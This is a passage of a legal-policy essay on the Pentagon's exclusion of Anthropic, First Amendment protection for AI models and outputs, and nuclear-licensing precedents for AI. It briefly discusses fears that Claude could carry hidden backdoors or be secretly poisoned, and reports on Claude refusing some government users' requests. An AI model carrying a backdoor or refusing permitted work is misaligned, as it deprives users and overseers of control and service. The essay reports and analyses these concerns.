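The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's post. In it, he warned that Claude could contain hidden backdoors and that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, or see what military users type. The government did not rebut this evidence, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it.

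The D.C. Circuit majority focused on limits that Anthropic trains into Claude. The company trains the model not to help make biological weapons, for example, and to follow the broader principles in Claude's constitution. The majority noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. It also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform.

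Lin had treated what appear to be the same events as much less serious. Claude had refused requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In a conversation with another contractor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the overseas operation. Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

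The majority's argument makes a stronger case for the government than Michael's memo does. A model can refuse an order in combat without a backdoor, and no testing program can cover every situation. But signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have changed Claude's training. The two limits in dispute were only written terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The evidence gives the Pentagon a reason to worry about how Claude behaves, but it is a much weaker justification for punishing Anthropic for refusing to sign.

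### Whether the government punished speech

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for what it says on public issues. To prove retaliation, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

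Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, and its files contained no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when Lin asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

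The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The February 24 meeting supports this view, because Hegseth tied his threat to the clause two days before Amodei publicly refused. But the government told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever rights the contract gave it. She took this as a concession that signing the clause would not have spared Anthropic.

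The courts were also judging different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which the company's refusal to sign could explain. Lin also reviewed the ban on contractors' private dealings and the president's order to every agency. A dispute about autonomous weapons does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore more convincing for the broad measures than for the narrow exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

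In California, Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to give his order to the agencies, much as the steel companies had argued about Truman's seizure of their mills. Lin rejected this argument because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant purchasing statutes only in passing, and because a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She could still act against the agencies that had carried out the order, since she found that they had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

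### Notice and a hearing

Anthropic had no chance to answer the security allegations before Hegseth announced his decision. It learned their factual basis only after it sued. Lin held that this violated due process because the government had both damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

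She relied partly on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that before listing the company, officials had to notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing, unless they could show a specific need for urgency.

In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards. The 2018 law allows the government to act first and hear the company afterwards when national security is urgent, and the United States began sustained attacks on Iran on February 28. But Hegseth had also told Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. If the military could safely use Claude in wartime for half a year, it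 could probably have waited a week for Anthropic to explain in writing that it had no backdoor.

### How far judges should defer

Judges usually give officials more leeway on national security than on other subjects. At the May hearing, Judges Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority opinion calls for "more deference" on such questions and treats balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's job.

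Lin agreed that she owed the government deference but compared its stated fears with its behavior. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger. Michael was trying to close a deal with the company the day after the designation. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing the government's critics. Her ruling also has conservative support. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) criticizes the government's flimsy allegations and its officials' use of social media to attack the company.

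Courts have the most reason to defer to the government on predictions that a judge has no good way to test, such as how often Claude might refuse an order in battle. They have much less reason to defer on a factual question like whether a backdoor exists, or on whether officials meant what they said.

### Lee's case against constitutional rulings

Thomas Lee, a law professor at Fordham, argues that courts should not decide such disputes on constitutional grounds (Legal Theory Blog, *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). In his view, the First Amendment does not protect a classified contractor's public campaign to control how the Pentagon uses a product it has paid for. Even if it did, he says, judges should apply the test for government employees and contractors, which weighs their free speech against the government's needs, and should give great weight to the president's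 command of the military. He considers the due process claim even weaker because Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the ban.

Lee thinks purchasing statutes already protect contractors well, and he calls the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the 2018 law "suspect", so he is not simply siding with the Pentagon. He worries mainly that Congress cannot undo a constitutional ruling. He fears that judges would give rich and politically powerful companies "quasi-sovereign control" over national defense, and he wants Congress and the public to set any limits on military AI.

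Lin's ruling gives Anthropic no control over the military, which is the best answer to Lee. The Pentagon can still drop Claude, buy from a competitor and require its next contract to allow any lawful use. But it cannot go beyond its role as a customer to punish the company for its opinions. Lin refused to apply the contractor test because a customer has no power to tell other businesses whom they may deal with, and she added that Anthropic would win under that test too. She also pointed out that the government's valuation figures came from the months after her March injunction had blocked most of the damage.

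The statutes Lee trusts also would not have defeated the president's order to every agency. In Lin's court, only the free speech and due process claims did. Without those claims, a president could bar a company from all federal business because of its chief executive's essays. Lee's advice is more persuasive for the narrow exclusion. If the D.C. Circuit adopted Henderson's reading of the 2018 law, Anthropic would win without the judges having to decide whether its bargaining was speech.

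### The appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

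The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government would need to appeal the August judgment separately to overturn it. If the Ninth Circuit then agreed with Lin about speech and the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the dispute.

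Under the two rulings together, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Boeing can still use Claude in its payroll office, and the Treasury can still buy it.

### Forcing a company to supply or retrain a model

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether he could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude. The answer probably depends on how much change the government wants from the company.

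The government could most easily defend an order for the existing Claude Gov without the two limits. Those limits were only contract terms, so Anthropic would not have had to alter the model. But the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government would answer that the rule covers matters such as price, and that Anthropic had already negotiated a special policy for the military. Courts have decided so few cases under the act that either side could win.

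An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. Developers cannot patch a model like Claude as they patch ordinary software. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic must train a new model to replace the old one. If the Pentagon demanded a Claude that never refused a military order, Anthropic could decline under the same rules because it does not sell that product. The company could also argue that the order compelled it to speak. Even if the government won, a judge would struggle to tell whether Anthropic's engineers were stalling or had tried and failed.

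Officials did once order Anthropic to keep supplying its services. Hegseth posted that the company "will continue to provide" them during the transition, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Nobody tested whether they could enforce this, because Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

Exclusion is a useful threat only while the government can buy from other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that he had "many other vendors to choose from". If a single company held a decisive capability, excluding it could hurt the Pentagon more than the company. Officials would then have to accept the company's terms or go to court over whether they could compel it.

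## Whether AI models and research are protected speech

Congress could fix many of the defects in the June export order and the Pentagon's designation by passing a clear licensing law, but that law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts presume that requiring a newspaper to get a license before it publishes is unconstitutional, whereas for a nuclear reactor they mostly check that Congress had the power to require the license and that the agency followed its rules. How far Congress can go in licensing AI therefore depends on whether an AI model is more like a newspaper or a reactor.

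A licensing law could affect five things that might be speech: research papers, the source code that programmers write to train and run a model, the weights that training produces, the outputs users receive, and the documents that set a model's values. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that policymakers are wrong to treat a model as simply open or closed, because each component has its own risks and benefits. Judges would also need to consider the components separately. They would almost certainly protect the papers and are least likely to protect the weights.

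### Research papers and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the bomb's design from public documents and interviews. The government still asked a federal judge to block the article, because the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them.

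In 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), Judge Robert Warren decided that a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb met that standard and barred its publication. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

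The ban lasted about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, another Madison newspaper printed a letter from an amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government announced the next day that it would drop the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, so it does not bind other judges.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a similar system for AI, in which agencies could classify research that might help someone build a dangerous model. They conclude that enforcing it against a publisher would be a classic prior restraint, and that the government would need hard evidence of the danger. Warren had such evidence, because the United States had already tested hydrogen bombs. They write that no precedent clearly allows a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even human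 extinction.

The incidents of 2026 have made AI risk less speculative, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers does far less damage than a hydrogen bomb. A paper on a cheaper way to train models is several steps away from any damage. The government would have a better chance of blocking a paper with working instructions for making a named model design a pathogen. It could keep research secret far more easily if it had paid for the work under a contract that required secrecy.

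### Source code and the encryption cases

In the 1990s, when American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, courts had to decide whether software is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export license, and he sued in 1995.

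A district judge ruled in Bernstein's case that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had too much discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The panel left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher say it denied that protection. The opinion is not binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

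The law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but would need a license to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back to the lower court because the export rules had just changed.

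The new rules, issued in January 2000, let people post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they notified the government. The lawsuits were only one reason for the change. Software companies had lobbied for years against rules that sent foreign customers to their competitors, and strong encryption was already available abroad.

EFF, which challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. The precedents help AI companies less than this argument suggests. Under *Junger*, the appeals court ruling that still stands, judges must consider what code does, and those who have done so have often sided with the government. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was partly expressive, but it upheld an order against posting it. Mark and Scher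 also cite the case of an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software. He argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a federal judge let the prosecution continue.

Harvard Law Review points out that current export rules exempt software that is already widely available, an exception that reflects First Amendment values. The exception would fit an open-weight model much better than it would fit Fable, whose weights Anthropic has never published. A lab that gave its weights to everyone might therefore be harder to control under these rules than one that sold limited access.

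### Weights

The case against protecting weights is that nobody writes or reads them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to share ideas. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone meant to convey a particular message and that the audience would probably understand it. Weights almost always fail both parts. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about weights but think the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them.

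Model weights can produce millions of answers that nobody chose, whereas a music file carries a song its maker chose. This difference is a better argument against protecting weights as speech than the fact that people cannot read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, but a ban on sharing a protest song would plainly restrict speech. Researchers are also getting better at interpreting weights, so the argument that people cannot read them will become less convincing.

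Paradis (2024) argues the opposite in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise editorial judgment when they decide which posts to show. A developer that trains a model to be polite or politically neutral does something similar. But that argument supports the developer's choices about tone and opinion much better than a right to distribute a tool that can hack into banks.

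The same decision also suggests the justices are unsure about AI. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* notes that almost every justice doubted whether using AI tools counted as protected speech, at least in that setting. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice at all when it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful.

### Outputs

The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should protect AI output even though a chatbot has no rights of its own. They relied partly on the rights of the company that made the chatbot, but more on users' rights to read its answers and to use it to speak. The Supreme Court had already protected listeners in 1965, when it struck down a law that required Americans to make a written request before the post office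 would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) makes a similar argument, and the think tank's announcement says that AI outputs are information the public has a right to receive. An advocate warned in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that without First Amendment protection, the government could require chatbots to recognize only two genders.

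Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that there can be no protected speech without a protected speaker. He would treat AI output more like listening or a loudspeaker, which the First Amendment protects less strictly because they only help people communicate. Lawfare's essay notes that ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing, so it is hard to call the answer their speech. But the essay accepts that courts should strike down a law that banned AI models from criticizing the government.

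Both sides would therefore stop open political censorship, and they disagree mainly about how hard it should be to justify a safety rule. Courts already allow laws against fraud, threats and help for terrorist groups, even though people can do all of these with words. So Bet On It's *LLMs and SCOTUS*, which describes Volokh, Lemley and Henderson as broadly in agreement, goes too far in arguing that almost all AI regulation is illegal once AI output counts as speech.

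Courts have said little about whether chatbot output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to the law firm Akin Gump.

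*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. *The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts the ruling with one from a Georgia state court, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

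The question is easier when a person adopts the output as their own. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. The plaintiff had made a parody video that used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice, and the video was clearly his speech, whatever tool he used. xAI's July 2026 lawsuit raises a harder question, because it challenges a Minnesota law against technology that makes fake nude images of real people. Mike Masnick of Techdirt has no sympathy for such apps but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional.

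Some AI output has no human reader, such as the commands an AI agent sends to a power station's computers. A court has little reason to treat those commands as speech. In 2000 the Second Circuit refused to protect a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because the seller had told them to follow it mechanically. Congress could rely on that ruling to regulate what AI agents do, and would face much less First Amendment risk than if it regulated what chatbots say.

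### Documents that set a model's values

Claude's constitution is much easier to classify as speech than Claude's weights, because people wrote it in ordinary English and it takes positions on honesty and power. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier and McMullan, 2026) argues that efforts to shape a model's values have the most leverage in such documents, but warns that regulating their contents raises First Amendment problems. If Congress dictated the text, that would be much like writing a newspaper's editorial policy.

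*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) draws on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create custom wedding websites for same-sex couples, because they would express a message she rejected. Anthropic could make a similar argument if officials ordered it to train Claude on values it opposed. The argument would be weaker if officials only wanted the existing model. It would also be weaker against a law requiring every model to refuse to help make nerve agents, because that law would regulate a dangerous service rather than the company's opinions.

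The government has more freedom to set requirements for AI models when it is the customer. A July 2025 executive order told agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". Officials can specify what they want to buy, but the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what an organization says outside the funded program. A rule for the version of Claude that the Treasury buys would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than one that also covered the public version.

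Companies might also object to the reports that a license would require. Courts used to review factual disclosure rules for businesses leniently, but Lawfare explains that a 2018 Supreme Court ruling on crisis pregnancy centers made lenient review less certain. A rule requiring developers to report test scores would be fairly safe legally, but one requiring them to publish a statement that their product might end civilization would be much riskier, because they could reasonably argue that the statement is a disputed opinion.

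### One licensing law under three tests

Suppose Congress passes a law under which a developer must get the Commerce Department's approval before publishing the weights of any model that scores above a set level on a test of how much it helps a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer may still publish its papers and source code and sell access to the model through its own servers. The department refuses to approve one model, and its developer sues.

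The judge might treat the refusal as a *prior restraint*. If weights are like a magazine article, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It could easily show irreparable damage, since nobody can recall published weights. But the law would probably fail because the government would struggle to show that the damage was certain or immediate. Someone would still have to use the model, obtain the materials and succeed in a laboratory.

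Mark and Scher think courts would apply a more forgiving rule to a licensing system than to an outright ban on publication. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system because officials could delay a film and leave the theater owner to fight them in court. From such cases, Mark and Scher draw four requirements:

- clear standards
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
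- a burden on the government to justify refusal

The law would have a good chance if it included all four. The deadline would be the most dangerous part, because an understaffed agency might have to either approve a model it had not finished testing or refuse it without good evidence.

*Strict scrutiny* applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The judge might use it here because the test depends on what the model writes about biology. The government would then need a narrowly tailored law and a compelling interest, and preventing mass deaths is clearly compelling. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher think this precedent fits biological weapons better than the more abstract risk of losing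 control of an AI system.

Tailoring would be harder to prove. If a Chinese lab had already published an equally capable model, the American developer could argue that blocking its own model protected nobody. Even if no such model existed at first, one might appear before the lawsuit ended. A threshold so low that it caught nearly every new model would also fail. The result under strict scrutiny is uncertain and would depend heavily on how good the test was.

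*Intermediate scrutiny* applies when a law regulates conduct and restricts speech only incidentally. The Supreme Court used it in 1968 to uphold the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest. The law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech. It may not restrict much more speech than necessary, but it does not have to be the least restrictive option.

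Lawfare's essay concludes that SB 1047 would probably have survived this test. The California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have restricted the release of weights if a developer could not reasonably rule out mass-casualty abilities. The essay compares the bill to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. It adds that the bill would have failed the test if regulators had rejected every safety certification without reading it or set standards that nobody could meet.

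A court would also be most likely to apply intermediate scrutiny. In its 2025 TikTok ruling, the Supreme Court assumed that the law affected speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and gave Congress considerable leeway on national security. But that law concerned a foreign owner and the data of 170 million Americans. An American developer that wanted to give away its own model would be a more sympathetic challenger.

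### Room for open-weight models

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. Whether a law survives those rulings could depend on its wording. Nobel and colleagues note that some proposed license conditions would rule out open release altogether. A developer cannot monitor everyone who has downloaded its weights or update every copy, so a law that required either would amount to a ban. Governments tried to restrict a few kinds of open-source software, such as encryption and DVD-copying tools, but never came close to outlawing open-source software itself.

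*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is good advice, because clear standards and quick access to a court would help developers even if courts decided that weights are not speech. The voluntary system that the White House created in 2026 falls short here because its standards are secret. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled that a Rhode Island commission had unconstitutionally censored books by sending distributors "advice" backed by hints of prosecution. If weights are speech, an open-weight developer under similar pressure could cite that case.

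Dean Ball has called for First Amendment lawsuits over frontier AI, but a broad victory for AI companies might lead to stricter controls earlier in development. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, predicts that if courts protected every use of a model, the government would try to stop companies from training the most capable models. The prediction is plausible because running a huge data center is an industrial activity, whatever the company plans to publish afterwards, so the government has a stronger case for regulating training. Even so, a judge should not misread the Constitution to avoid stricter controls on training.

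Developers could still object that limits on training prevent speech before it exists. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on only a few large newspapers. A computing threshold would also apply to only a few companies, so those companies could make a similar argument. Congress could answer that argument more easily if the threshold covered every large training run, including runs for models that design proteins or forecast the weather, and if Congress could show why runs of that size are dangerous.

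## What nuclear and biological regulation shows

Nuclear energy is the closest American precedent for controlling a dangerous technology before anyone uses it. Congress made almost all of it government property in 1946, then in 1954 let licensed companies build reactors. American and German courts upheld reactor licensing, and their reasons are a guide to what an AI licensing law would need. In biology, governments have mostly controlled research funding and dangerous organisms.

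### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* a year after Hiroshima. It put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent and could remove for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the armed forces objected to a commission decision, their secretaries could appeal to the president.

The commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, including any that a private laboratory made later. It also owned every plant that could produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, although companies could run these plants under contract. The government had to pay for what it took. An owner who thought the price too low received half immediately and could sue for more. If Congress applied that rule to Anthropic at its early December share price, shareholders who rejected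 the offer would get about $1.1 trillion up front.

The act revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making bomb material, and compensated their owners. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the commission within 60 days. For AI, the reporting duty would matter more than the patent rules, because developers protect their models mainly as trade secrets.

The act's secrecy rule was even broader, covering "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissionable material and using it for power, unless the commission had cleared the data for publication. A physicist with no government job could therefore create a secret by doing a calculation at home, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret". The litigation over *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

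The act also banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. Britain, a wartime partner, lost most of its access to American work and tested its own bomb in 1952. A similar AI law could push allies into building their own frontier models.

Congress closely oversaw the commission through a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". Before licensing any new civilian use, the commission also had to report on the likely social, economic and international effects and wait 90 days while Congress was in session. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after critics had complained for years that it was too close to the industry.

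The 1946 act let courts review the commission's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Export law excludes most judicial review, so the atomic program was, on paper, more open to court challenge than the Commerce Department's 2026 order against Anthropic.

### The bomb and the presidency

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the president's consent at least once a year for making atomic weapons, and it let the president transfer them to the armed forces. But it set no rules for using them, as President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out. Truman had decided in August 1945 that the military needed his express authority to drop a third bomb. Presidents kept that power even after the military took custody of most of the weapons, a transfer that began under Eisenhower.

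The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the bomb changed the American constitution in practice. Congress funded the Manhattan Project although most members did not know what it was, and Wills thought later presidents extended this secrecy to much of foreign policy and war. Elaine Scarry, a literature professor at Harvard, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the Constitution because a president can launch them without a vote of Congress and with the help of very few people. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and an ordinary war also needs many soldiers willing to fight.

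The bomb alone cannot explain why presidents can wage war without Congress. William McKinley sent troops to China in 1900 without a vote of Congress, and Truman fought in Korea with conventional forces. A large permanent army probably mattered as much as the bomb. The bomb also did not give Truman more power at home, since the Supreme Court stopped him from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War. Congress could take back some of the power to wage war. Since 2016, members have proposed banning a nuclear first strike unless Congress has declared war, but the ban has not passed.

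Defenders of presidential control reply that a missile can reach the United States in about half an hour. That is a good reason to let the president retaliate without asking Congress, but a poor reason to let the president order a first strike alone, since there may be time to ask.

AGI could move more power to the president than the bomb did, because a president could use it to audit tax returns or run an agency. Wills's history also suggests that Congress should act before a secret military AI program is running, because after that it will be trying to limit powers that officials already use.

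### Private reactors and a cap on liability

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build, own and run reactors under license. The government continued to own the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

Nuclear industry spokesmen told Congress that companies would leave the industry unless it limited their liability for accidents. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for a single accident at $560 million. Reactor owners had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, then about $60 million, and the government covered the other $500 million. Congress later made companies give up their legal defenses after a serious accident, so that victims would not have to prove fault. It also made each reactor owner contribute up to $5 million after an accident at any plant. By 1978, if an accident had reached the cap, reactor owners would have paid $315 million,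 insurers $140 million and the government $105 million.

An environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two planned plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap. A district judge struck it down, finding that it bore no rational relation to the possible damage and encouraged carelessness. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It treated the cap as economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. The justices thought a guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for suing a utility that might go bankrupt. They also relied on expert opinion that damage was extremely unlikely to exceed the cap, and on Congress's promise to help if it did.

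Congress could probably cap AI developers' liability under the same lenient test. The evidence would be weaker, though, because people inside Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest models. The Court also noted that the cap did not weaken the safety reviews that reactor owners had to pass. If Congress capped AI companies' liability without creating a licensing system, the companies would get the protection without having to pass such reviews.

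The shared fund is a better idea to borrow. A developer that had to help pay for its rivals' accidents would have a reason to care about their safety. With only a handful of frontier developers, each would have to contribute far more than a reactor owner did.

### Licensing in steps

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let a company start building a fast breeder reactor, which can make more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. Three unions objected. The commission admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant radioactive material, but it expected further research to settle the matter before the reactor started.

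Seven justices upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). They read the 1954 act as creating two steps. To start building, the company needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run safely at the site. To operate the finished reactor, it would need a firm finding that the reactor was safe, and would then have to raise the power gradually, with a public hearing at each stage. The commission could not consider the money the company had already spent.

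Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wanted to be responsible for a white elephant. The reactor started up in 1963, and some of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Congress could likewise require one approval before a large training run and another before release, followed by a gradual increase in the number of users. A reactor cannot melt down before it is started, but a model is ready to use as soon as training ends. A spy could then steal it, or its developer could use it internally without ever releasing it. The approval before training would therefore have to include more of the safety review than a construction permit does. Douglas's warning suggests that the regulator should also announce before training which test results would block release, while the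 developer has less money at stake.

### Enemy attacks and a two-year pause

Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected to two reactors planned about 25 miles south of the city because Cuba might bomb them. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to consider enemy attacks, which it regarded as the military's responsibility. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The court called the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it gave the agency without detailed instructions for carrying it out.

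A court today would probably still accept a broad AI licensing law if Congress clearly required licenses for frontier models and told the agency to protect public health and safety. The details would be less secure because judges since 2024 must decide for themselves what a statute means, whereas in *Power Reactor* the justices gave weight to the commission's reading of its statute. Congress would therefore be wise to write the two licensing steps into the act.

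Copying the *Siegel* rule on foreign enemies would be a mistake, because theft by foreign spies is one of the main dangers of a frontier model. A different rule is consistent with the opinion, because the court said Congress expected license holders to guard nuclear material against loss or diversion, and stealing model weights is more like stealing plutonium than like bombing a reactor.

Even for reactors, the rule soon looked too lax. In 1972, three hijackers threatened to crash an airliner into the nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the complex suspended operations (Deinken, *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear Power*). In 2006, the Ninth Circuit held that the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could not automatically leave terrorism out of its environmental reviews.

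A licensing agency can also pause a whole line of work. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended its decisions on whether companies could recycle plutonium from used reactor fuel, for about two years. President Carter had asked for a delay while governments studied ways to recycle fuel with less risk of spreading nuclear weapons. One company had nearly finished a recycling plant in South Carolina. The Third Circuit upheld the pause in *Westinghouse Electric Corp. v. NRC* (1979).

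That ruling may be the most useful of these precedents for anyone who wants the power to pause AI development. The companies had no right to recycle plutonium without a license, so the agency could stop them by not deciding whether to grant one. An AI developer today needs no license to train a model, so officials who want to stop the developer must find a legal power to do so.

### Kalkar

The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in West Germany, sued to cancel the reactor's building permit. In 1977 an appeals court in Münster decided that the country's Atomic Energy Act was unconstitutional because it allowed such reactors without a more specific decision by parliament (*Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*). The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the act in its *Kalkar* decision (1978).

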